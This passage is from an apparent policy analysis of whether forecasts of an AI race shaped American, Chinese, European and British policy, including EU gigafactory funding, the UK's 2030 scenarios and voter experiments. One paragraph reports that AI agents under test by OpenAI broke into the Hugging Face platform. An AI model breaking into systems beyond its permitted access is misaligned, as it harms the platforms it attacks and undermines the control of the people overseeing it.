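The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws is a better test, because its supporters relied heavily on fear of China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025 as part of a larger bill. Supporters ran adverts warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand". But the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with many Republicans unwilling to override their own states. Fear of China was not enough to pass an unpopular measure, even though both parties in Congress talked of a race.

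Safety standards for military AI can fall without a vote. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West compare AI with nuclear and other defence systems, for which engineers must show that the risk of failure is below an accepted limit. No such limits exist for AI models like those behind chatbots. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and some safety organisations have substituted their own looser tests and used a supposed arms race to justify speed. Armed forces could then adopt unreliable systems that an enemy can exploit. They call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, since a country that lowers its safety standards for fear of losing its security ends up less secure. This harm would follow even if China did not respond.

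Abiri finds a similar but weaker pattern in China. When regulators issued rules for chatbots and other generative AI in July 2023, they dropped a proposal to require licenses for all such services but kept security assessments and strict controls on political content. Some scholars think the softer rules were meant to help Chinese companies compete. The rules cannot have been a response to the American call to race for AGI, which came much later. The government was also worried about an economic slowdown.

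The only direct evidence that the Action Plan weakened Chinese supporters of guardrails is the Chinese participant's complaint in Shanghai about its opening line. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, reported the complaint. Sacks was there for the World AI Conference in July 2025, just as the White House released the plan. The effect is plausible, because officials who want to move faster can cite an American declaration of a race when arguing with cautious colleagues. But the evidence is one remark by an unnamed person who had a reason to tell Americans that their rhetoric was harmful.

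Official Chinese policy did not visibly turn against safety that summer. At the same conference, Li Qiang announced a global AI governance plan that called for AI to be safe and controllable. In February 2025, leading Chinese researchers had founded an association, with government support, as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. If the American Action Plan weakened Chinese supporters of AI safety, it did so in debates that foreigners cannot see.

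### Can fear of a race prevent one?

A forecast of an AI race would be self-defeating if it frightened both governments into restraint. Whether it does probably depends on what they fear. Amadori and colleagues distinguish a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first country to build superintelligence can overpower all others, from an "extinction doctrine", which holds that nobody can control superintelligence. People who hold either view expect very rapid progress, but the first view implies that a government should hurry, while the second implies that it should want everyone to stop.

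In the stag hunt described at the beginning, each state gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, restraint is the better choice when p is above about 67 per cent. Now suppose that any race, by one state or both, carries a 20 per cent chance that humans lose control of AI, an outcome worth −10 to each state. Racing alone is then worth 0.4, because 80 per cent of 3 is 2.4 and 20 per cent of −10 is −2. By the same calculation, a race between both is worth −0.4 to each, and holding back alone is worth −2. Restraint is now worth 6p − 2 and racing 0.8p − 0.4, so restraint is better once p exceeds about 31 per cent.

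| Situation | Trust needed if AI stays under control | Trust needed with a 20 per cent danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 67% | 31% |
| Stag hunt in which a rival's lead is disastrous (−4) | 86% | 57% |
| Prisoner's dilemma (racing alone is worth 5) | No amount is enough | 44% |

The danger of losing control of AI makes restraint easier because a state cannot escape it by racing. It even makes trust matter in the prisoner's dilemma, where each state would otherwise race whatever it expected the other to do. This depends on both governments believing that they face the danger themselves. If American officials think that only China would lose control of its AI, they will want to finish first.

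Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew that conclusion in 2024, arguing that a healthy lead would give the United States time to slow down and make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that his argument assumes China would not attack while it was falling behind or refuse American terms afterwards, and that an American government would care enough about safety to use the time. The Trump administration had shown little interest in doing so. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States share its safety research even without an agreement, as it shared methods with the Soviet Union for preventing unauthorised nuclear launches.

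Some people who had promoted the race came to fear it. In a 2025 paper written with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that officials in a race might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. They compared taking that risk to playing Russian roulette. Their warning suggests that belief in a dangerous race can lead people to seek limits on AI development as well as faster progress.

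The American and Chinese governments began to talk about AI in 2026. That spring, Transformer noted reports that they were considering official discussions led by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary. Bessent had just written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). The channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack.

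Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of agreement on some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024, the same month the commission called for a race, so this kind of restraint predates the alarm of 2026.

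American companies accepted some voluntary limits on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI) with Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The government was to publish minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Auditors may catch dangerous practices, but these commitments do not require any company to slow down.

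Fear of a race is only one possible reason for these steps. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in gave both governments a reason to want an incident channel even if neither expected a race to AGI. The first reports of talks came months before the break-in, so it cannot explain them, but it may explain why the talks produced an incident channel. The accord also suited an administration that preferred voluntary commitments to new laws.

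The competition continued during the talks. In the month of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States extended its chip controls to foreign data centres that supply Chinese companies. Both governments seem willing to limit accidents and some military uses while they compete over chips and markets, much as Washington and Moscow opened a crisis hotline in 1963 while continuing to build missiles.

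## The European Union's forecasts of falling behind

The European Union (EU) repeatedly predicted that it would fall further behind the United States and China as they competed for the lead in AI. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and manages much of the EU's spending, used these predictions to support plans for huge data centres and later a delay to parts of the EU's AI law. The forecasts probably drew Europe further into the race, but there is little sign that either country sped up in response.

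### What the forecasts measured

In its first AI strategy, in April 2018, the Commission put private investment in AI in 2016 at €2.4 billion to €3.2 billion in Europe, against €6.5 billion to €9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1 billion to €18.6 billion in North America. It warned that without more effort Europeans would end up as consumers of AI developed by others. The coordinated plan it issued with the member states that December aimed for more than €20 billion a year of public and private investment over the following decade.

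The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, also counted the companies, universities and institutes that worked on AI. On that measure Europe was much closer to the two leaders. The centre later estimated that the EU had invested between €7.9 billion and €9 billion in AI in 2019, less than half of the annual target.

The Commission's yearly strategic foresight reports are closer to scenario exercises. The 2021 report looked ahead to 2050 and named data management and AI among ten areas where the EU should strengthen its ability to act. Since it also covered climate change, population and threats to democracy, it gave ministers no special reason to hurry over AI.

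Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, made the best-known forecast in September 2024, in a report requested by Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. The report, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), focuses mainly on productivity. The gap between American and European output had grown from just over 15 per cent in 2002 to 30 per cent in 2023. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) quotes Draghi as saying that European productivity would be slightly better than American productivity, excluding the American high-tech sector. Fraunhofer ISST, a German research institute, quotes the report's central prediction that Europe "currently looks set to fall further behind".

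Draghi thought Europe had already lost the cloud computing market but that AI offered another chance, according to *With AI, EU has opportunity to capitalise on digital, says Draghi* (Kroet, 2024). He returned to the subject in September 2025 with a new count of large models, reported in a Reuters story on the website of the radio station 97.9 WEVE.

| Forecast | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2018 | Private investment in AI, 2016 | Europe at most €3.2 billion; North America at least €12.1 billion |
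| Draghi, September 2024 | Share of world technology revenue, 2013 to 2023 | EU down from 22% to 18%; US up from 30% to 38% |
| Draghi, September 2024 | Origin of foundation models since 2017 | US 73%; China 15% |
| Draghi, September 2024 | EU companies that use AI | 11% |
| Draghi, September 2025 | Large foundation models produced in 2024 | US 40; China 15; EU 3 |

heise online's *Draghi competition report* gives the figures for foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and for company use in 2024. A shortage of European models is a reason to build data centres for training them. But if the problem is that only 11 per cent of companies use AI, staff training and better software might help more, whoever built the models. Chinese planners concentrated on adoption in 2025. The EU also promised to promote adoption, but its most expensive new proposal was for training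 models.

Draghi rejected the idea of competitiveness as a "zero-sum game" over market shares, and much of his report was about energy prices, defence and trade. But he also warned that Europe could come to depend completely on foreign AI models, and this made slow growth look like a security problem.

### How much of the €200 billion is new public money

In February 2025 von der Leyen announced InvestAI, an initiative to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this in private money. *AI Continent Action Plan*, by the campaign group Open Future, describes the other €50 billion as a top-up through InvestAI, including €20 billion for AI "gigafactories". Most of the EU's share was to come from existing programmes, according to Techzine's *EU launches InvestAI*.

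The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (April 2025) said that the "global race for leadership in AI is far from over". It proposed up to five gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 advanced processors. The largest of the EU's existing "AI factories", which give researchers and companies access to supercomputers, had up to 25,000.

The Commission justified the gigafactories partly by forecasting that the next generation of models would bring a leap towards AGI, or systems that match human abilities. It concluded that Europe needed far more compute to take part. China's detailed adoption plan, published four months later, did not mention AGI. In these documents, at least, the EU had accepted more of the American account of the race than China had.

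The Commission promised a formal call for bids by the end of 2025 but did not publish it until 30 July 2026, after the EU had changed the law to allow public support. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the call is for four sites with at least 75,000 processors each and three with at least 100,000. The plan had therefore grown from five sites to seven, but four of them could be smaller than originally required.

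Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU and national governments promise to buy computing time once a site opens, rather than pay for its construction. The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the site's computing equipment, and national governments must at least match them. Private investors pay for construction up front but can count on some of their future income.

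| Sum | What it covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| €200 billion | InvestAI target, public and private | Mostly private pledges |
| €30 billion | Expected total for seven gigafactories | Bids due by 12 November 2026 |
| €20 billion | Private share of the €30 billion | Depends on the winning bidders |
| €10 billion | EU and national share of the €30 billion | Mostly conditional |
| €4 billion | EU money for later expansion | Depends on the budget after 2027 |
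| €1 billion | EU money for the first phase | Committed; states must at least match it |

DW (2026) reports the split between public and private money. If national governments match the EU's €1 billion exactly, the first phase will have €2 billion of public money, a fifteenth of the advertised €30 billion. The full €30 billion, about $34 billion, would be roughly 5 per cent of what the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend in 2026. Construction has not begun, and the European Commission's *AI Gigafactories* gives 2027 as the start date for the first site.

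The smaller AI factories are further along. Slides from the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, list 19 factories in 16 countries, at a cost of €2.6 billion. The EU announced this initiative in January 2024, eight months before Draghi's report, so the report can at most have encouraged the EU to expand it.

### The race to regulate

Until about 2024 the EU was best known for another kind of competition, the race to regulate AI. Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, argued in 2021 that the race to develop AI had also produced a "race to AI regulation". A government might want to regulate early because clear rules reassure customers and companies, which helps AI spread. Early rules may also become a model for other countries, in which case domestic companies will already comply. Smuha therefore saw regulation partly as a way to compete in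 AI, but she also considered whether countries would compete through different rules or converge on similar ones, and whether either would be desirable.

The EU's AI Act, proposed by the Commission in 2021 and in force since August 2024, fits her account fairly well. The law bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. European officials hoped that trustworthy AI would become a selling point. But a race to regulate does not in itself speed up AI work. The EU was also not clearly first, since China's rules for chatbots and other generative AI date from July 2023.

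In November 2025 the Commission proposed a law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to delay and simplify parts of the AI Act. The EU's Council, which represents national governments, gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for high-risk systems would have applied. Companies now have until 2 December 2027 to comply for most of these systems and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

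The link to Draghi's forecast is visible but not very strong. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, quotes his complaint that excessive regulation can put European companies at a disadvantage. Draghi also called for a pause in the high-risk rules in September 2025, two months before the Commission's proposal (Particle News, *Draghi warns EU is falling further behind*).

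The delay also had a practical cause. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that were supposed to show companies how to comply. The first standard appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Many governments had also been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the law. The EU might well have postponed these rules even if Europe had led the world in AI.

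The omnibus did not abandon regulation for the sake of a race. It added new bans to the AI Act, and the Commission estimated that its original proposal would save companies at most €429.5 million a year, which is small compared with the investment gap. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act demands too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Consumer and civil-rights groups considered them a serious loss of protection. Both could be partly right, since a delay of sixteen months or more reduces people's protection during that time but does not make the eventual rules much easier to follow.

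### How security entered European technology policy

*The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (Mügge, 2023) examines how the language of security changes what regulators do. Earlier research described governments providing security by regulating companies, where they might once have acted directly. Mügge argues that as officials come to treat digital technology as a security matter, they also bring security aims into rules that once served mainly commercial purposes. He considers this a challenge to the EU's role as a global regulator. Foreign governments may copy a rule that makes their own markets work better, but they have less reason to copy one designed to protect Europe from outsiders.

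Security arguments have also made it easier for the Commission to support industry. *How EU industrial policy got its groove back* (2026), which studies four cases including the EU's chip subsidies and its law on critical raw materials, finds that the Commission overcame business opposition by presenting intervention as protection for the EU's common market. But tight budgets and disagreements between member states kept the EU from matching American or Chinese spending. The gigafactories face the same obstacle, since most of the EU's contribution depends on a budget that member states have not yet agreed on.

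As in the United States, not all security language about AI in the EU refers to a foreign rival. *From Infrastructural Power to Redistribution* (Chander and Gürses, 2024) connects the EU's digital projects with the needs of police forces as well as armies.

### Europe in American and Chinese documents

*Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how the three powers see one another. The study analysed 81 official documents published between 2016 and mid-2023. It treated each power's documents as a story and coded three parts: the setting (whether the world is confrontational, competitive or cooperative), the other powers' roles and motives, and the plot (what the power wants from AI and how it intends to get it).

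| Power | How it sees itself | How it sees the others |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Leader under challenge | China as main rival; Europe as a like-minded but difficult partner |
| China | Catching up, then leading by 2030 | United States as the leader to overtake; EU as a regulator and possible market |
| EU | One leader among several | United States as competitor and partner; China as systemic rival |

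The paper concludes that the EU is more of a "bystander" to the contest between the United States and China, though it wants to lead on international norms and standards. It also suggests that governments want to lead in AI partly for prestige. This could explain why the EU would join a race it has little chance of winning, since staying out would mean admitting that it is no longer a leading power.

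An early version of the study, Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann (2023), in *Narratives of "Tech Wars"*, describes the method in more detail. All three researchers coded the same three texts, compared their coding, revised the categories and repeated the process with three more texts. The Chinese documents rarely named the United States or the EU, so the researchers also coded vaguer phrases such as "major developed countries" and inferred from the context who was meant. Some of the findings on China therefore depend on interpretation, but the near absence of direct references to Europe in 15 Chinese documents does not.

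In 2023 the researchers thought it very unlikely that the three powers' rhetoric would draw them into a security dilemma. By 2026 they thought their results reinforced expectations of an intensifying race between the United States and China. The 2023 version reported results only for China, so the change may reflect the more confrontational American documents as well as later events. The documents studied predate Draghi's report and the AI Continent Action Plan, and a study of newer ones might find a more competitive Europe.

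### Other reasons for the European turn

European leaders worried about falling behind long before they worried about AI. The AI Now Institute's *Situating the Current Political Moment* traces similar fears about Japan and the United States to the 1970s and 1980s. It also cites 1993, when the Commission's president, Jacques Delors, blamed Europe's economic troubles on too little investment in high technology. The same concern had already led to ESPRIT, the computing programme of the 1980s. Even without AI, Draghi would very probably have asked for more investment in some advanced technology.

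The United States pressed Europe too. American companies and officials disliked European digital rules, and *Injecting Security* (2023), a report by the Washington think tank CEPA, criticized the US government for not effectively opposing them. The report called for allies to put innovation and competitiveness first in the name of joint security. At the Paris summit where von der Leyen announced InvestAI, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

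American export controls may have done more than this advice to make Europeans want their own AI. The worldwide licensing system of January 2025 would have limited chip sales to some EU countries. Two members of the Commission protested, and the Action Plan cites their statement when it argues for secure European supplies. Washington dropped the system in May, but by then European officials had seen that even an ally could lose access to American chips. Controls aimed mainly at China thus gave Europe a reason, separate from any European forecast, to seek independence.

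Companies lobbied for the changes to the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) says that the trade association had led industry calls to simplify the law since early 2025. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and the final law contains those dates. But the Commission had already proposed them as the latest possible dates, so the lobbying achieved less than the match suggests. American companies wanted fewer obligations and had no interest in helping Europe catch up with the United States, but the European fear of falling behind was a useful argument for them.

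The forecasts probably had more influence on spending plans than on the AI Act. The Action Plan took up some of Draghi's proposals, and Computer Weekly reports that von der Leyen had promised to carry out his reforms. But an independent tracker found that the EU had fully implemented only about 11 per cent of his 383 recommendations by September 2025. The $500 billion Stargate plan, announced about three weeks before InvestAI, may have influenced the size of the European target.

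### Whether the superpowers responded

Neither the United States nor China seems to have spent more on AI because of Europe. American companies were already spending far more than the EU proposed, mostly to compete with one another, and the US government measured its lead against China. Chinese planners had little reason to fear the EU's gigafactories, which did not yet exist and, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026), would run on American chips.

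By Richardson's arithmetic, an overestimate of a rival's spending does not come true if the rival doesn't react. Suppose Europe spends 10 plus half of what it expects a rival to spend, while the rival spends 20 whatever Europe does. A correct forecast leads Europe to spend 20. If European analysts overestimate the rival's spending by 20, the mistake costs Europe an extra 10, but the rival still spends 20. European officials were also largely right about the size of the actual American lead, so they were mostly reporting a race already under way.

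Europe affected debates about AI rules in China and the United States. Chinese documents discussed European work on AI ethics and standards, and Senator Cruz held up European regulation as a warning to Americans. *How national narratives drive AI policy* (Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues, 2026) argues that the different stories told in Washington, Beijing and Brussels lead to clashing policies and make international cooperation harder. Europe could help make cooperation harder without causing anyone to build AI faster.

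The money the EU does spend may even help the American companies it wants to depend on less. European gigafactories will buy American chips, and the tender allows large foreign cloud companies to be their main early customers, with some exemptions from the rules on European control. Open Future suspects that few other customers need enough compute to make such large sites profitable.

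## The United Kingdom's scenarios and its AI investment plans

In 2023 the British government invited China to a summit on the dangers of AI, and its science advisers described five possible futures for the technology without predicting any of them. By early 2025 the government was promoting "homegrown" AI and had replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its AI testing institute. Britain is therefore a useful test of whether a set of scenarios leads to calmer policy than a single alarming forecast. The scenarios seem to have had little effect on spending, and most of them were pessimistic about cooperation anyway.

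### How the 2023 scenarios treated rivalry

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, prepared the scenarios for the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) reports that more than 70 experts contributed. GO-Science grouped 27 uncertain factors into five: how capable AI would be, who would control it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate.

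GO-Science then imagined two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty, which gives 32 possible combinations. It tested every pair of extremes and discarded combinations containing a pair that made little sense together. Ruling out one pair removes eight combinations, because the other three uncertainties can still go either way. Thirteen combinations remained, and the experts voted to help choose five that were varied and interesting.

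| Scenario for 2030 | AI capability (1–5) | Global cooperation (1–5) | Relations between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | Cyber and military incidents between blocs |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | Countries race to develop AI before their adversaries |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | Authoritarian states use AI for espionage and interference |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | Governments want to cooperate but make slow progress |
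| AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | Growing willingness to work together |

Only one scenario, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", contains an outright AI race between states, but no scenario scores above 3 for cooperation. GO-Science left out favourable futures because it wanted officials to test their policies against hard problems. The most cooperative scenario is also the one in which AI improves least. The experts thought highly capable AI could set off an arms race, so they thought high capability and low cooperation went together naturally.

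An official who expected rapid progress in AI would therefore have found no scenario with a cooperation score above 2. This has since become more of a problem. In AI Disappoints, systems still struggle with complex multi-step tasks in 2030, but by February 2026 the best models could already succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 12 hours.

GO-Science nevertheless called closer international cooperation a "low regret" action, meaning one that would help in every scenario. Its scenarios left out anything the British government might do, so that officials could test different policies against the same background. But this meant readers could not see how a British policy might change another country's behaviour.

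### Competition as a starting point

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024), the seventh edition of a series published since 2003, looks ahead to 2055. It covers many subjects besides AI, including climate, population and space. GO-Science had treated relations between countries as uncertain, but the ministry put "global power competition" first among six forces that will shape the future. It expected companies and states to compete more intensely for a technological edge, and economies to depend increasingly on AI.

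The ministry dealt with uncertainty by describing five "pathways" to different world orders. In the first, climate disasters, organised crime, a new pandemic and disruption to satellites push governments to cooperate. One sign of this pathway would be a global agreement on regulating technology. Competition persists in the other four, in which an American-led order survives, China builds a rival bloc, a regional war breaks up the world economy, or states lose control to companies, cities and criminal networks. Even the cooperative pathway begins with accelerating competition, so a planner could study all five without questioning whether rivalry would grow in the next few years.

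The UK Ministry of Defence says that nobody can predict the future and that it wants to help readers "minimise bias". The previous edition of its *Global Strategic Trends* warned that planners might otherwise assume a future that fits their preconceptions. Neither the ministry nor GO-Science appears to have tested whether officials who read about several possible futures fixate less on any one of them than officials who read a single forecast.

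The closest evidence comes from a small public consultation on GO-Science's scenarios. The participants read about five difficult futures and did not respond by putting faster progress first. They found AI's risks easier to imagine than its benefits and agreed that safety mattered more than capability. But the consultation had no comparison group that read only one forecast, and participants may have concentrated on risks because GO-Science had left out the favourable scenarios.

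### The 2026 scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, uses much the same method as the 2023 scenarios but a different scale for cooperation. In 2023, the top score of 5 meant that countries shared resources and aligned their rules. In 2026, it means that countries agree on shared standards while strategic competition and military AI continue. The average cooperation score rose from 1.8 to 2.4, but the top of the scale now represents less cooperation.

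In the most extreme new scenario, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work from 2029. The United States and China are in an arms race as tense as the Cold War, and developers neglect safety because they fear falling behind. In another, Augmented Growth, serious accidents persuade America's allies and others to agree on safety standards, though some countries may be cheating. GO-Science did not estimate how likely any scenario was. But it did in effect forecast continued global competition, with the United States and China leading separate spheres of influence, because it listed this among the developments it expected across most or all of the scenarios.

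The new report also suggests that officials ask whether their own proposal makes a particular scenario more likely, which amounts to checking for a self-fulfilling forecast. However, this question is only one of the report's many suggestions, and GO-Science does not explain how to answer it.

### From Bletchley to "homegrown AI"

At the Bletchley summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on managing the risks of AI together. Inviting China made sense if the main danger was AI that criminals could misuse or that nobody could control, since Chinese systems could cause such harm too. *Frontier AI*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's discussion paper for the summit, called a shared understanding of the risks essential.

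Delegates could also read an October 2023 companion paper from the Government Office for Science, which included a range of scenarios for 2030. The full scenario report did not come out until April 2025. The scenarios' clearest use was therefore as diplomatic background for a meeting about shared dangers.

The Labour government elected in July 2024 soon focused on economic growth. That month the technology secretary asked Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired a government research agency, to write a plan for AI, according to UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published his plan, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), on 13 January 2025. One of its three main parts is titled "Secure our future with homegrown AI".

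The UK government responded to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* on the day it was published, promising to increase Britain's "sovereign" compute at least twentyfold by 2030. This target makes the plan an official forecast. The government called the expansion critical if the country was to "keep pace". It also promised a new supercomputing facility that would double the capacity of the AI Research Resource, a national service for researchers and smaller companies.

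Britain's target of a twentyfold increase in sovereign capacity over five years means doubling about every 14 months. According to GO-Science, the performance of the leading clusters of AI chips has doubled every ten months since 2020. At that rate they would become 64 times as powerful in five years, so Britain could meet its target and still fall further behind. The comparison is rough, because the target covers a whole country's capacity and the GO-Science figure covers only the most powerful individual clusters.

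By January 2026 the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report listed 38 of the plan's 50 actions as complete. The government had also created five AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres, and said they were bringing in billions of pounds of private investment. As with the European gigafactories, such totals are a poor guide to public spending. An action can also be marked complete before the construction that follows from it is finished. At the end of 2026 the deadline for the compute target was still at least three years away.

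### Safety, security and defence

In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute's work may have changed less than the new name suggests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute says it has tested models since November 2023 in areas critical to national security and public safety. However, it wrote the report after the renaming and may have described its earlier work in newer language.

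GO-Science made the same substitution in 2026, when it renamed the "safety" uncertainty in its scenarios "security". The renamed uncertainty still covered whether humans could control AI and whether criminals would misuse it. Since "security" here need not refer to a rival state, the new name is only weak evidence that Britain had joined a race.

The Strategic Defence Review, which set out the threats facing Britain and the armed forces it would need, followed in June 2025. It is more closely tied to official foresight than the Action Plan is. Asia Times described *Global Strategic Trends* as an early milestone in the review, and Defence Online reported that its findings would inform the review. The foreword to the UK Ministry of Defence's *FOEs 2040* later cited *Global Strategic Trends* and the review together.

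It is harder to show that *Global Strategic Trends* changed the review's conclusions. The UK Ministry of Defence had already written of "persistent global competition" in its 2022 AI strategy, which listed AI among the technologies essential to modernising the armed forces. British defence planners therefore believed in this competition at least two years before the 2024 edition appeared. Earlier editions may have encouraged that belief, but so did the actions of other states, above all Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

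### Did the scenarios keep cooperation open?

GO-Science says departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios to test policies. It does not name a policy that changed as a result, and it has an interest in showing that its work is useful. No public record appears to tie the scenarios to a particular ministerial decision.

The scenarios may still have made cooperation easier to defend. A government whose advisers said that China was certain to race would have found it harder to invite Chinese officials to the Bletchley summit. But GO-Science prepared the scenarios to support that summit, so they are unlikely to have been the reason for holding it. Officials also had the same scenarios in February 2025, when Britain alone joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris summit's joint principles. If the advice stayed the same while the policy changed, something else probably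 influenced the policy more.

Worries about growth explain the Action Plan better than American pressure does. In his statement to Parliament, the technology secretary linked the plan to economic growth, well-paid jobs and better public services. Clifford began work six months before President Trump returned to office. The law firm BCLP noted in January 2025 that progress on rules for developers of the most powerful models seemed to have stalled while the government focused on innovation and investment.

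American influence is more plausible in the following month. In Paris, Vice President Vance criticised regulation, Britain sided with the United States over the joint principles, and the British government renamed the institute. GO-Science later wrote that Britain had aligned itself more closely with the United States than the EU had. The timing does not prove that the US government asked for any of this, and a British government eager for investment might have taken the same steps to please American companies.

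The Action Plan also contained specific proposals for ministers to approve. GO-Science's scenarios, like the American *Global Trends 2040*, gave ministers little to announce, so those who want to act may look for a different document.

The British scenarios fairly clearly fail the causal test, because the rivalry between the United States and China was well under way before 2023 and there is little evidence that the scenarios shaped any decision. Chinese officials attended the Bletchley summit, but nothing suggests that China spent more on AI because of a British document. GO-Science judged in 2026 that only American or Chinese laboratories had the money, talent, power and infrastructure to achieve AGI within five years, so a British supercomputer would give Chinese planners little reason to hurry.

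Britain's plans may also have been less of a response to foreign rivals than the Alvey programme was in the 1980s, when officials presented it as an answer to Japan. Its best chance of influencing the race was probably to host talks between rivals. It had brought American and Chinese representatives together at the Bletchley summit to discuss shared dangers, but its refusal to sign the declaration at the Paris summit may have made it harder to do this again.

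## Experiments and games that test what race forecasts do

British officials had the same scenarios before and after their AI policy changed, but nobody can test what they would have done with a single alarming forecast in 2023 instead. Researchers can make that kind of comparison on a small scale by randomly dividing people into groups, giving each group a different text about an AI race, and asking everyone the same questions. Since only chance decides who reads which text, a clear difference in the answers probably comes from the text.

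### American voters

GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, tested three such texts on American adults. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, all respondents first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. One group read nothing else, while each of the others also read a short news article. Everyone then said how far they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse, and how far they agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

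| Article | Person quoted | Agreement with more military AI | Agreement with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US should invest heavily to stay ahead of China | A National Security Council official | No clear change | No clear change |
| An arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk | Down 27% | No clear change |
| The same risk of war; AI should benefit all people | Stephen Hawking | No clear change | No clear change |

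According to GovAI (2019), the polling firm YouGov matched the 2,000 respondents to the American population by gender, age, race and education. Each respondent was randomly assigned to one of four groups with equal probability, so about 500 people read each version. The article about staying ahead of China was the closest in content to official forecasts, and it did not clearly raise support for military AI.

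The comparison group had also read that a race was beginning, so this result does not rule out an effect from the forecasts. The experiment tested arguments about what to do in an arms race and could not show how people would have answered if nobody had told them about one.

The 27 per cent drop is also less impressive than it looks. It is a drop in average agreement, not the share of people who changed their minds. Hawking's article warned of the same catastrophic war without having the same effect, so Musk's name or the exact wording may have mattered as much as the warning. GovAI also estimated six effects, one for each article on each statement. Even if none of the articles had any influence, there would be roughly a one in four chance of at least one estimate being statistically significant by the usual test.

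On average, respondents weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated. A politician could therefore find support for both military AI and talks with China in the same electorate.

Surveys that give every respondent the same text can produce different results from experiments. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries including China and the United States, found that people who saw more risk in AI supported its military uses more. The researchers had expected the opposite. Perhaps people who think AI is dangerous want their own army to have it, but a third factor, such as a general fear of foreign threats, could explain both attitudes.

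Many Americans also misjudge who is ahead. In June 2026, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent thought the United States was, and another third were unsure, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*. In Richardson's model, a lasting error of this kind keeps spending high. But people who believe China leads do not necessarily want to race. In the same survey, 22 per cent considered it not too important or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

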